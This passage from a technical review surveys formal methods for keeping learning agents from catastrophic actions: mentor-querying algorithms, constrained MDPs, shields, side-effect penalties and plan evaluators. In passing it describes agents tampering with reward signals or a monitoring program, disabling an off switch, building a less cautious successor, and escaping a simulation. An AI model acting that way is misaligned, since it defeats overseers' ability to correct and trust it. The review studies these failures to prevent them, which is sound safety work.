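- Plaut and colleagues start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions well when it hears the right answer after every step. They run it only on a random selection of steps, on which the agent asks. With k questions expected over T steps, the bound on its mistakes becomes T/k times the bound for a run of k steps.
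- They add the distance check. The remaining mistakes now happen only in familiar situations, where they cost little, so the total risk of catastrophe goes to zero.
- They show that the same algorithm, without any change, also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

The last step of the proof splits the lost reward into two parts. The first comes from the agent taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and the second from the agent being in worse states than the mentor would have reached. The proof limits the second part by applying the safety guarantee to the probabilities of moving between states. If the agent is never more than 1 percentage point more likely than the mentor to be in any given set of states, the second part is at most 0.01 points per step. The overall loss is at most T + 1 times the bound on total risk. Since that bound goes to zero, the loss per step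 does too.

The reduction requires an algorithm that avoids catastrophe under every payoff function consistent with local generalization, including those under which sitting still is catastrophic. Avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment does not guarantee high reward, because an agent that sits still may be safe there and earn nothing.

The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. For n = 1 the exponent is 3/4. Ignoring constants, the bounds for a million steps are then about 32,000 questions, or 3% of steps, and a loss of 32,000 points. For n = 10 the exponent is 21/22, and both bounds rise to about 534,000, so the agent could ask on more than half its steps and still lose more than half the points. Reducing the bound on questions to 1% of steps would take 100 million steps for n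 = 1 and 10^44 for n = 10.

The exponent is high because the mentor's answers have to cover the space of states. At a million steps in one dimension (n = 1), the algorithm treats states within 0.001 of each other as similar, so about 1,000 answers cover a space of length 1. In ten dimensions, it allows a distance of 0.28, which is already loose, and still needs about 285,000 answers to cover the space. Allowing for permanent mistakes does not make the exponent worse. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound, which assumes that every error is recoverable, has the same exponent.

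### An adviser who never enters a trap

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning doesn't need a measure of similarity. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes how the world works and how the adviser behaves. The sets of states and actions are also finite. Under every hypothesis, the adviser must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it has at least some minimum probability of taking the best long-term action.

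At the start of each interval, the agent randomly draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it has not yet discarded. If the adviser would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent delegates the choice to the adviser. After every step, it updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

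Suppose a coding agent has narrowed the location of the live database to one of two folders, A and B. It plans to delete A, but A might hold the database, and a sane adviser would never delete that, so the agent delegates to the adviser. The adviser deletes B, which rules out B as the location. From one delegation, the agent has learned that deleting A would be fatal, without anyone trying it.

Kosoy gives later rewards less weight, which creates an effective horizon instead of a fixed number of steps. With a horizon of a million steps, and ignoring constants, Kosoy's agent loses about 32,000 points, as in the one-dimensional case of Plaut and colleagues, but it delegates only about 32 times. It also approaches the best possible policy, even if the adviser takes the best action only occasionally. The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues only compares the agent with its mentor.

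The bound on the loss includes a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, this factor raises the bound from 32,000 to a million points, which is the maximum possible loss. The horizon would have to be about 100 trillion steps for the bound to fall to 1% of the maximum possible loss. The bound describes the worst case, so the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

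### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many world models, whose predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far. They require only that the possibilities the agent considers include the true world and the mentor's policy.

Their agent keeps the most probable world models until these cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%. Each plan's worst-case figure is the lowest amount it would earn under any of these models, and the agent picks the plan with the highest one. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates what the mentor would earn. The agent asks when this estimate exceeds its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or when its worst-case figure is zero.

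Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, but it must be one that a program could recognise within certain limits on time and memory.

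The proof uses a model that is identical to the true world until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Before the event, the model and the true world make the same predictions, so no observation can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model among those it considers, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then takes a different action or asks the mentor.

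The probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the agent's initial belief in the true world and c is the weight of the doomsday copy relative to the true world. If both are 0.001, limiting the probability of failure to at most 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. With β that high, the agent has to take a great many strange worlds seriously. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent becomes more confident in the true world. If w rises to 0.5, a β of 99.9995% is enough for the same limit.

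The agent can improve on its mentor's choices. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. However, Cohen and Hutter give no rate at which the agent catches up with its mentor, and they describe the agent as tractable only when its set of world models is very simple.

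### A large loss that the agent never sees

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler design that produces similar caution. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that much lower ones are possible, say −999. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel action and a lot to lose. The agent maximises ordinary expected reward, but it hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below. If the worst possible reward is −999, a 0.2% probability of receiving it forever is enough to trigger the handover, since 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1.

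The agent also follows a mentor at random times to learn what it might be missing. Over T steps, it does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a number of steps that grows slightly faster than T^(2/3). The random periods with a mentor become rare slowly. Under the theorem's schedule, if each step's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, then after a million steps the agent has a 1% chance per step of starting such a period, and each period lasts about 230 steps. It therefore still spends about 70% of its time following mentors. After a trillion steps, this falls to about 4%.

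The safety guarantee has no probability of failure, unlike Cohen and Hutter's. If the worst imagined reward is low enough, the agent never causes an event before one of its mentors does. Each additional bit in the shortest program that recognises the event doubles the required magnitude of this reward. For a program of 125 bytes, the worst reward must be about −10^301. The bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to this magnitude, so the theorem is useful mainly for events that are very simple to recognise.

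Both agents avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot achieve a result that requires superhuman performance if achieving it is a simple event that no mentor can bring about. They also warn that the agent might create a successor without the same caution, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Doing without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. On each step, the agent can abstain and get a reward of 0, or run an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. That policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened.

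Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that caution cannot help if every situation is far from what the agent knows. For example, a run might last 1,000 steps, with every situation at a distance of 1,000 from what the agent knows and rewards changing by at most 1 per unit of distance. Acting once loses 999 points in a bad world, while never acting forgoes 1,000 points in a good one, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in without acting.

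Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and abstains even there if its evidence already shows that acting is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs. If all the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the average loss per step goes to zero. This is a weaker target than total risk going to zero, and it relies on abstaining being harmless, which is not the case for a car on a motorway, for example.

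### What the guarantees require in practice

| Work | What must hold | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Safe mentor, learnable policy class, local generalization | Total extra risk goes to zero | Many questions |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same, for changes of state as well | Average reward approaches the mentor's | Hardly any saving in questions with many dimensions |
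| Kosoy | Short list of hypotheses, sane adviser | Average reward approaches the best possible | Bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses |
| Cohen and Hutter | True world and mentor among the models | Mentor's level in the limit, probably no new kind of catastrophe | No rate, intractable in general |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | True world among all computable models, safe mentors | Best mentor's level on most steps, no simple new catastrophe | Not computable |
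| Liaw and Plaut | Harmless way to abstain, good policy for familiar situations | Average loss goes to zero | No learning far from the familiar |

All but the last of these need a mentor who is available when the agent asks. If each answer takes a minute, answering the 32,000 questions in the one-dimensional example takes about 530 hours, and answering the 534,000 in the ten-dimensional example takes more than four working years. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, which tests agents in a video game, treats the supervisor's time and effort as a drawback of asking.

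 That 2024 study leaves the cost out of the agent's reward, because its size relative to the harm varies so much between applications.

The mentor also has to be very reliable. If one answer in 10,000 is fatal, the chance of getting through 32,000 answers is about 4%, even without counting errors that the agent copies. Kosoy's adviser must avoid traps in every state, including states it would never have entered itself. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same difficulty, since a mentor who takes over has to start from whatever the agent has already done. An engineer who would never have stopped a data migration halfway may not know how to continue safely from there. These mentors only have to choose a safe action, though, not recognise every dangerous one, so evidence on how well people review an agent's actions is only indirectly relevant to these proofs.

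The agent must also notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a distance measure based on size alone places spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together, and local generalization fails. A better measure would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the full measure, only the distance to the nearest situation for which it already has an answer, but the 2025 proof requires this distance to be exact. Plaut and colleagues compare that to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They also assume that the agent sees everything relevant about its state, such as whether a backup exists when it works on a server. They prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in their model, even with a finite VC dimension and smooth situations.

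The agents in these proofs may also need too much computation to be practical. The 2024 algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in its finite approximation. At the settings of the million-step example, the proof allows for up to 410,000 policies if the VC dimension is 1, which a computer can handle, but up to about 10^56 if it is 10, which is far too many. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks already approximate the kind of inference their agent relies on, so that engineers might be able to build a version of it with existing methods. They add that only experiments can show whether such an agent could be both safe enough and capable enough for real tasks.

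## Stating the goal or the constraint in advance

A mentor gives an agent outside information while it works. Designers can also supply such information before the agent starts, by stating what it should achieve or must not do. The agent can then reject a catastrophic action the first time it considers one, without asking anybody. This works only if the statement covers the catastrophe and the agent recognises that the action would cause it.

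### Scoring the state of the world instead of the reward received

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. In reinforcement learning, that number is the reward the agent receives. The reward arrives as an input, so an agent can sometimes raise it by tampering with the input. For example, a coding agent rewarded for the free disk space that a monitoring program reports could edit that program to report more.

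*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses Ring and Orseau's formal version of this problem. Their agent may have access to a "delusion box", which lets it replace its observations with any others it chooses, including the maximum reward of 1 on every step. Suppose the agent believes with probability P that the box exists, and that it would average a reward of 0.8 without using it. Using the box is then worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 0.8·P + (1 − P). The agent will therefore prefer the box once P exceeds about 83%, and it can become more certain that the box exists by exploring.

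Hibbard's remedy has two steps. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the states of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q)·u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and the sum runs over every history z of hidden states that is possible under the model. If utility is 1 when the customer database exists and 0 when it doesn't, an agent that is 90% sure the database exists has a utility of 0.9. A command that the model predicts will delete the database would lower this utility to nearly 0, even if the agent has never received a low reward for deleting anything.

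In one of Hibbard's examples, three hidden on-off variables cycle through seven configurations, with a 1% chance of a disturbance on each step. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point each time it guesses the third correctly. It could overwrite its observations, but it leaves them alone because it would then miss the next disturbance and guess less accurately. If the cycle were never disturbed, an agent that had learned it would have no reason to keep watching. Hibbard relies on examples like this and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that some utility functions directly favour self-delusion, while an agent whose utility depends only on the state behind its observations has no incentive to delude itself.

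The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must contain a description that the agent can later match to something in the model. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when "John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent to identify both John Smith and his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A wrong match could be worse, because an agent that matches "the customer records" to a weekly export would protect the export and might delete the live database.

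Hibbard's agent also has an initial training period, in which a different utility function makes it learn about its environment. The goal that protects the records does not apply until this period ends, so the agent could destroy them during training.

### Limiting expected cost

The usual way to add a constraint to reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which gives each step a cost as well as a reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state the problem in a form that, for a single cost, is

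maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The policy is π, and r and c are the reward and cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The cost could be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the limit d, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later steps count for less.

Most methods solve this by turning the limit into a price. They look for the solution of

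min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)

This expression is the Lagrangian of the problem, and λ is its multiplier. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. When λ is fixed, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this the typical method.

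### A penalty and a limit on the same choice

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a risky action, which gives a reward of 10 and has a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a safe action, which gives a reward of 9. If the designer sets a penalty of 500 for a catastrophe, the risky action has an expected reward of 10 − 0.001 × 500 = 9.5, so the agent still takes it. A penalty of 1,000 would give both actions an expected reward of 9.

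If a limit of 0.0005 on the probability of a catastrophe applies to each decision, it excludes the risky action, however large its reward. The formula above limits only the average, however, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under such a limit may be to choose actions at random. An agent that chooses between the two actions by tossing a coin has an average risk of exactly 0.0005 and an average reward of 9.5 per decision. Over 1,000 decisions, it has a 39% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the same warning about an industrial process with a maximum temperature, where the constraint limits the expected violation over many episodes but does not forbid any single violation.

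The training procedure also has to find the right penalty, λ. Suppose λ starts at 500 and increases by 50 after each round in which the agent takes only the risky action. It reaches 1,000 after ten rounds. If the procedure estimates the risk in each round from 10,000 real decisions, the agent causes about 100 catastrophes over those ten rounds. Stating a limit in advance therefore doesn't remove the need for trial and error unless the procedure can estimate the risk from a simulator or a world model.

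A world model can also be wrong. If it estimates the risk at 0.0001, a tenth of its true value, the limit of 0.0005 allows the risky action, and the break-even penalty rises to 10,000.

| Rule | Choice if the agent estimates the risk at 0.001 | Choice if it estimates the risk at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 500 | Risky (9.5 against 9) | Risky (9.95 against 9) |
| Penalty of 5,000 | Safe (5 against 9) | Risky (9.5 against 9) |
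| Penalty of 20,000 | Safe (−10 against 9) | Safe (8 against 9) |
| Limit of 0.0005 per decision | Safe | Risky |
| Limit of 0.00005 per decision | Safe | Safe |

The limit of 0.0005 is exactly what the designer wanted, but it doesn't correct the wrong prediction. A stricter limit leaves room for error, but the designer has to guess how large the error might be. It also rules out more of the useful actions. If the agent estimates risks correctly, a limit of 0.00005 forbids actions ten times safer than the risky one.

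### Choosing what to limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common kinds of limit. A "joint chance constraint" limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state during a run, which is close to what people usually mean by avoiding catastrophe. With a limit of 0.0005 for the whole run, the agent in the example could take the risky action at most once per run, and in only half its runs. Wachi and colleagues describe such problems as very hard to solve directly. Some methods instead limit the expected number of unsafe steps. This number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so keeping it under the limit also keeps that probability under the limit. Other formulations require the cost to stay below a threshold on every step with probability 1, including during learning.

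Discounting can weaken a limit without anyone noticing. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 counts as less than 0.0005 if it comes 757 steps after the start, so a policy that is certain to cause a catastrophe at that step would meet a limit of 0.0005 on discounted cost. Discounting makes sense for a reward that people would rather have sooner, but losing a company's records is no less harmful if it happens next month.

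Some designers choose a fixed penalty by hand instead of setting a limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They give a simple problem in which no fixed penalty produces the best solution that meets the limit. Any penalty below 1 produces a solution that breaks the limit, and any penalty above 1 gives up far more performance than necessary. In another case, finding a suitable penalty for training a neural network to use only half its parameters took seven full training runs.

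Ramirez and colleagues also care about who can check the requirement. Raising a limit from 0.0005 to 0.005 openly relaxes it, but lowering a penalty from 2,000 to 900 may look like routine tuning. In the example, that lower penalty changes the agent's choice from safe to risky. They accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data.

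### Shields

A shield is a program that stops an agent from taking forbidden actions, so the agent cannot break a rule to get more reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build shields from a rule and a simplified model of the environment. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, next or always. Their examples include a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre, and a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds after it opens.

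A computer builds the shield by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It marks every state that breaks the rule as lost. It then marks every state from which the environment could force the agent into a lost one, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent out of the marked states.

Suppose a rule requires at least one copy of the customer records to exist at all times. There are two copies on separate disks, and under the model, one disk may fail at any step. The shield stops the agent from deleting either copy, because the disk holding the other one could fail next. If a disk does fail, the shield allows only the action that makes a new copy. A rule that only prohibited deleting the last copy would have allowed the agent to delete one of the two.

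Alshiekh and colleagues use a car heading for a cliff to show why a shield has to look ahead. In a simple version, the car moves as many squares per step as its speed, and braking lowers the speed by one before each move. At speed 4, it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares to stop, so the shield has to intervene at least that far from the edge. If ice makes the brakes work only on every other step, the car needs at least 12 squares, so a shield that assumes a dry road would intervene too late.

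A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Because the shield also works during training, the agent can explore without breaking the rule. The guarantee does not depend on how well or how fast the agent learns, but it requires the model of the environment to include everything the real environment might do.

With a model like this, a shield guards against every failure the model includes, however unlikely. In the earlier example, it would block the risky action whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.001 or 0.0001. It fails only if the model leaves out the catastrophe, for example by recording two copies as being on separate disks when they are on the same one. But including every conceivable failure can make the rule impossible to guarantee. If both disks might fail at once, no action is certain to preserve the records.

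### What the designer forgot to forbid

All these methods need somebody to say what counts as a catastrophe, but no designer can list every object at risk, as with the robot and the vase. Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective that covers only one aspect of the environment implicitly assigns no value to anything else, so the agent may cause major damage for even a tiny advantage in its task. They think designers really want the agent to do the task subject to common-sense constraints.

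An agent searching for reward can find a harmful action that the rules don't forbid. Suppose an agent earns a point for each gigabyte it frees on a server, and the rules protect every database but don't mention a 400-gigabyte folder of scanned contracts. The more of the other large files the rules protect, the more likely the agent is to delete the contracts.

Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that engineers can specify how a self-driving car should respond to a cyclist or a waiting pedestrian because the car's model of the world is a small part of their own. But an AI that learns a model of a whole society may understand things its designers don't, so they cannot write detailed safeguards for those things. Hibbard imagines a chief executive who tells such a system to maximise profits. A person would weigh that instruction against norms such as not killing or stealing,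 but the system considers only the legal costs of breaking those norms unless its instructions include them.

Hibbard argues that no set of rules can adequately describe human values, and that AI systems should learn those values statistically from people. This avoids the need for a complete list, but the agent depends on a learned judgement of what people value, which has the same weakness in unfamiliar situations as a reward model.

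### Penalising irreversible change in general

Many catastrophes take away options from the agent or other people, so a general penalty on losing options could cover some harms that nobody thought to list. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract β·d from the reward on each step, where d measures how far the present state is from a baseline state and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot crossing a room walks around a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time, but a robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs. A constraint against all irreversible change would forbid making the omelette, however large the reward.

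The baseline answers the question "compared with what?", and each simple answer encourages some unwanted behaviour.

| Baseline | What the world is compared with | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Preventing changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing since it began | Undoing its own useful work |
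| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | Ignoring delayed damage, unless the penalty also covers later effects |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and an agent with a starting-state baseline removes it to stop the customer eating it, because eating it is irreversible. For the second, they reward an agent for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the edge and breaks. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. To handle delayed damage, they compare what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on with what would have happened if it had also skipped its last action.

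The measure of deviation can be wrong as well. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, it is already at its maximum after one irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states s:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|)·Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of states, sₜ is the present state and s′ₜ is the baseline. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. It is 0 if the agent can't get there and 1 if it is already there. Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. Its penalty is the average change in the reward the agent could still earn under each function.

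Krakovna and colleagues tested these penalties in small grid worlds, with scores scaled so that 1 is the best performance and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. Agents without a penalty scored 0, as did agents penalised for being unable to return to the baseline. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. In the sushi restaurant, however, agents using either measure with a starting-state baseline scored 0, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.8.

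The designers stated the penalty in advance, but these agents had to learn which actions were irreversible. They explored for 9,000 episodes, with a reset after each, and learned from their own moves which states they could still reach. To protect a live server, an agent would need a world model that already predicts what a deletion does. Calculating reachability exactly also requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider impractical for anything much more complex than a grid world.

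A penalty that counts all states equally can be small even for the most important loss. Suppose a state records which of n irreplaceable files exist, and the agent can only delete files. Deleting any one of them puts half of all states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5 whether the file is the customer database or an old log. Each further deletion halves the number of states still reachable. If the agent has already deleted ten old logs, deleting the database adds only about 0.0005 to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback, but somebody must then provide information about which states matter. Attainable utility has a similar weakness, because losing the customer database may add nothing to the penalty if none of the auxiliary rewards depends on it.

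Doing nothing can also be an unsafe baseline. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. A stepwise baseline includes that crash, so, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, the agent receives no penalty for side effects the crash would have caused, such as spilled coffee. The penalties can also affect whether people can stop the agent. In a world with an off switch, agents learned to disable the switch when an inaction baseline was combined with a penalty only on lost options. Penalising gains in options as well prevented this, but can discourage useful changes.

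### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design in 2017, in which the agent considers every reward function that fits the stated one in the environments it was written for. Suppose the designer tested "one point per gigabyte freed" on servers that held only caches and logs. The results fit a true reward that gives databases no value, but also one that subtracts a million points for losing a database. An agent that plans cautiously across these possibilities does not delete the first database it finds, even though its stated reward favours deleting it.

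The agent has to notice that databases are new and have some way to weigh the possible rewards. Amodei and colleagues suggest starting from the belief that a random change is more likely to make things worse than better, since the world is already fairly well suited to people. Krakovna and colleagues point out that inverse reward design also assumes the stated reward was right in the training environment. If a test server did hold a database and nobody noticed the agent deleting it, the agent would take the reward as evidence that databases don't matter.

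### Fixed costs and formal guarantees

The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun has proposed an "objective-driven" design. In his 2022 position paper, a world model predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to, a cost module scores those states, and the system searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. Some cost terms are built in, and training cannot change them. Another part of the cost module, the critic, is trained to predict future costs. LeCun has since described built-in terms that act as guardrails whatever task the user sets.

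Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that nobody knows how to write fixed cost terms that would reliably give a capable AI the motives its designers want. The designers face the same matching problem as Hibbard's, because they would have to write a formula that recognises "the company has lost its records" in the internal states of a model that doesn't exist yet. The system also relies on its learned critic to predict any harm beyond the steps it simulates, and the critic may have learned only from costs that did not include a catastrophe.

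The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal, which David Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, aims for stronger assurance. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. A shield is a small example of the same idea, since a computer can prove that the shield enforces a rule in a simplified model.

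Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that people can model the physical world accurately enough for such proofs to give strong guarantees about it. A proof about a server may be correct for the model but fail in practice when a technician unplugs the backup disk, because the model leaves out technicians. Supporters can answer that a cautious model can allow for the backup becoming unavailable at any time, without predicting the cause. That works for hazards people can describe in broad terms. But the more possibilities the model allows for, the fewer actions the verifier can approve, as with the shield that must survive both disks failing at once. A useful balance seems achievable for a narrow system with well-understood parts, but it is much less clear that anyone could find one for an agent that acts across a whole company or deals with people.

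### Rules in ordinary language

Designers can also state goals and constraints in ordinary language. Wachi and colleagues consider this approach promising because language models have improved. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe at length how each company wants its models to behave. Such documents can give reasons and examples as well as rules.

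A language model may work out that a rule such as "do not destroy data that the company may need" applies to things the rule's writer never thought of, such as a folder of scanned contracts or the key file that decrypts a backup. A formal rule about databases covers neither. The writer of the broader rule doesn't have to define the catastrophe precisely, but the model has to interpret the rule. It has to decide what "need" means, whether a two-year-old copy still matters and whether the user's instruction to free disk space counts as permission.

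The rule "avoid serious risks of data loss" also gives no number, so two models could both follow it but differ on whether a 0.001 chance is serious. Ramirez and colleagues value a stated limit because people can check whether a system meets it, but people have to interpret the written rule before they can check it. Rules can also conflict, for instance when one requires the agent to follow the user's instructions and another requires it to protect the company's data. Hibbard argues that a utility function can settle such conflicts because it assigns a value to every outcome. A written document can state priorities, but the model still has to determine which rules apply.

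Even a model that interprets a rule correctly can mispredict the result of an action. If it incorrectly treats last night's backup as successful, it may classify deleting the live database as compatible with a rule against permanent loss. Unlike a shield, a written rule also does not block actions by itself. It has an effect only if training makes the model follow it, or if another system checks proposed actions against it before they run.

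## Judging a plan before it is carried out, and the capability this takes

A plan evaluator can check a proposed command against a written rule and score outcomes that no rule mentions. Whether it prevents a catastrophe depends on how well it predicts what a plan will do and how well it judges the result.

### From proposal to action

When a coding agent has to free disk space on a server, the procedure could work as follows:

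1. The agent proposes several plans, such as clearing the cache or deleting the largest file.
2. A world model predicts what each plan would do, including effects that have nothing to do with disk space, such as whether customers could still log in.
3. A reward model or a set of fixed costs scores each predicted outcome.
4. The system carries out the best acceptable plan, rejects all of them, or asks a person if a prediction or a score is too uncertain.

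Nothing on the server changes until the fourth step. Afterwards, the system can compare the result with the prediction and correct its world model, but that only helps with later plans.

Leike and colleagues suggest splitting the agent into a plan generator, which writes a plan that people can read, and a plan executor, which carries it out. The user can review the plan before the executor starts. How well this review protects the user depends on how detailed the plan is. For example, if a user approves "remove old backups", the executor still decides which backups are old.

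### Scoring outcomes that have never happened

People can train a reward model on outcomes that have never happened. For example, they can describe a server with plenty of free space but no customer records, and rate it terrible. If the world model later predicts that a plan will lead to this outcome, the reward model gives the plan a low score and the agent drops it.

The agent can also use its world model to show people outcomes that haven't happened yet and ask them for ratings. Researchers have tried this in simulators. Leike and colleagues warn that generated videos of such events might leave out important details or make no sense to people. They think feedback in ordinary language may be more practical, and compare it to how people learn about bad outcomes from stories.

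Planning with the current reward model also removes one reason to tamper with it. If a plan involves editing the reward model to give everything the maximum score, the planner still judges the outcome with the unedited model, so the inflated scores don't count in the plan's favor. But planning this way does not correct mistakes the unedited model already makes.

### Looking for failures before the first real job

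In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a general model of learning to avoid catastrophes. It assumes an oracle, such as a quality analyst, who can say whether any sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic. The sequence can be imaginary, so training can start before the agent has done anything in the real world. During real work, the agent has no time to ask the oracle, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

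Christiano measures an agent's performance by two numbers, its probability of catastrophic failure and the reward it earns if it doesn't fail. Suppose one agent has a 0.1% chance of failing and otherwise earns 60 points, while another has a 2% chance and otherwise earns 90. If failure earns nothing, the second agent has the higher expected reward, about 88 points. Keeping the two numbers separate makes it clear that this agent is also 20 times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

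The oracle should call a sequence catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. If the oracle judged outcomes alone, no agent could be safe, because a fire could destroy the server whatever the agent did.

With unlimited access to the oracle, the designers can run the agent in every possible simulated environment before each job. Whenever it does something catastrophic, they add that sequence to its training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Christiano argues that this process must end if the learning algorithm is competent, but the search is far too large. An agent that sees one of 10 possible observations on each of 20 steps can face 10^20 sequences.

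A more practical version trains a second system, an adversary, to find the failures. The adversary chooses what the agent observes and wins if the agent does something catastrophic. The agent starts the real job only after the adversary has failed to cause a catastrophe a set number of times in a row. That record is reassuring only if the adversary is good enough to find the failures that the real world might cause. Christiano doubts that the method can work on its own.

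A good guess about which inputs cause failures can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find one. *Online Learning 2* describes Jessica Taylor's idea for using such a guess. Suppose an agent fails on one real input in a million. Testers who choose real inputs at random need about 3 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If they instead draw inputs from a guessed distribution that gives each input at least 1% of the probability it has among the actual failing cases, at least one test in 100 fails on average, and about 300 tests give the same 95% chance. The number of tests needed then depends on how good the guess is, however rare the failures are.

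The guess must contain this grain of truth for every policy the learner might choose, and *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that this may be very difficult. For example, if the testers never think of key files that decrypt backups, their tests may not include any. Failures during testing must also be harmless, so the method wouldn't work for an agent that could escape from the simulation.

### Prediction, recognition and doubt

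An evaluator can approve the deletion of a database because it wrongly predicts that a second copy will survive. It can also predict the loss correctly but treat it as unimportant, as a reward model might if its training data contained only worthless databases. The first mistake has to be corrected with better predictions and the second with better values. In either case, the evaluator can still avoid harm if it notices that its judgement is unreliable and asks for help.

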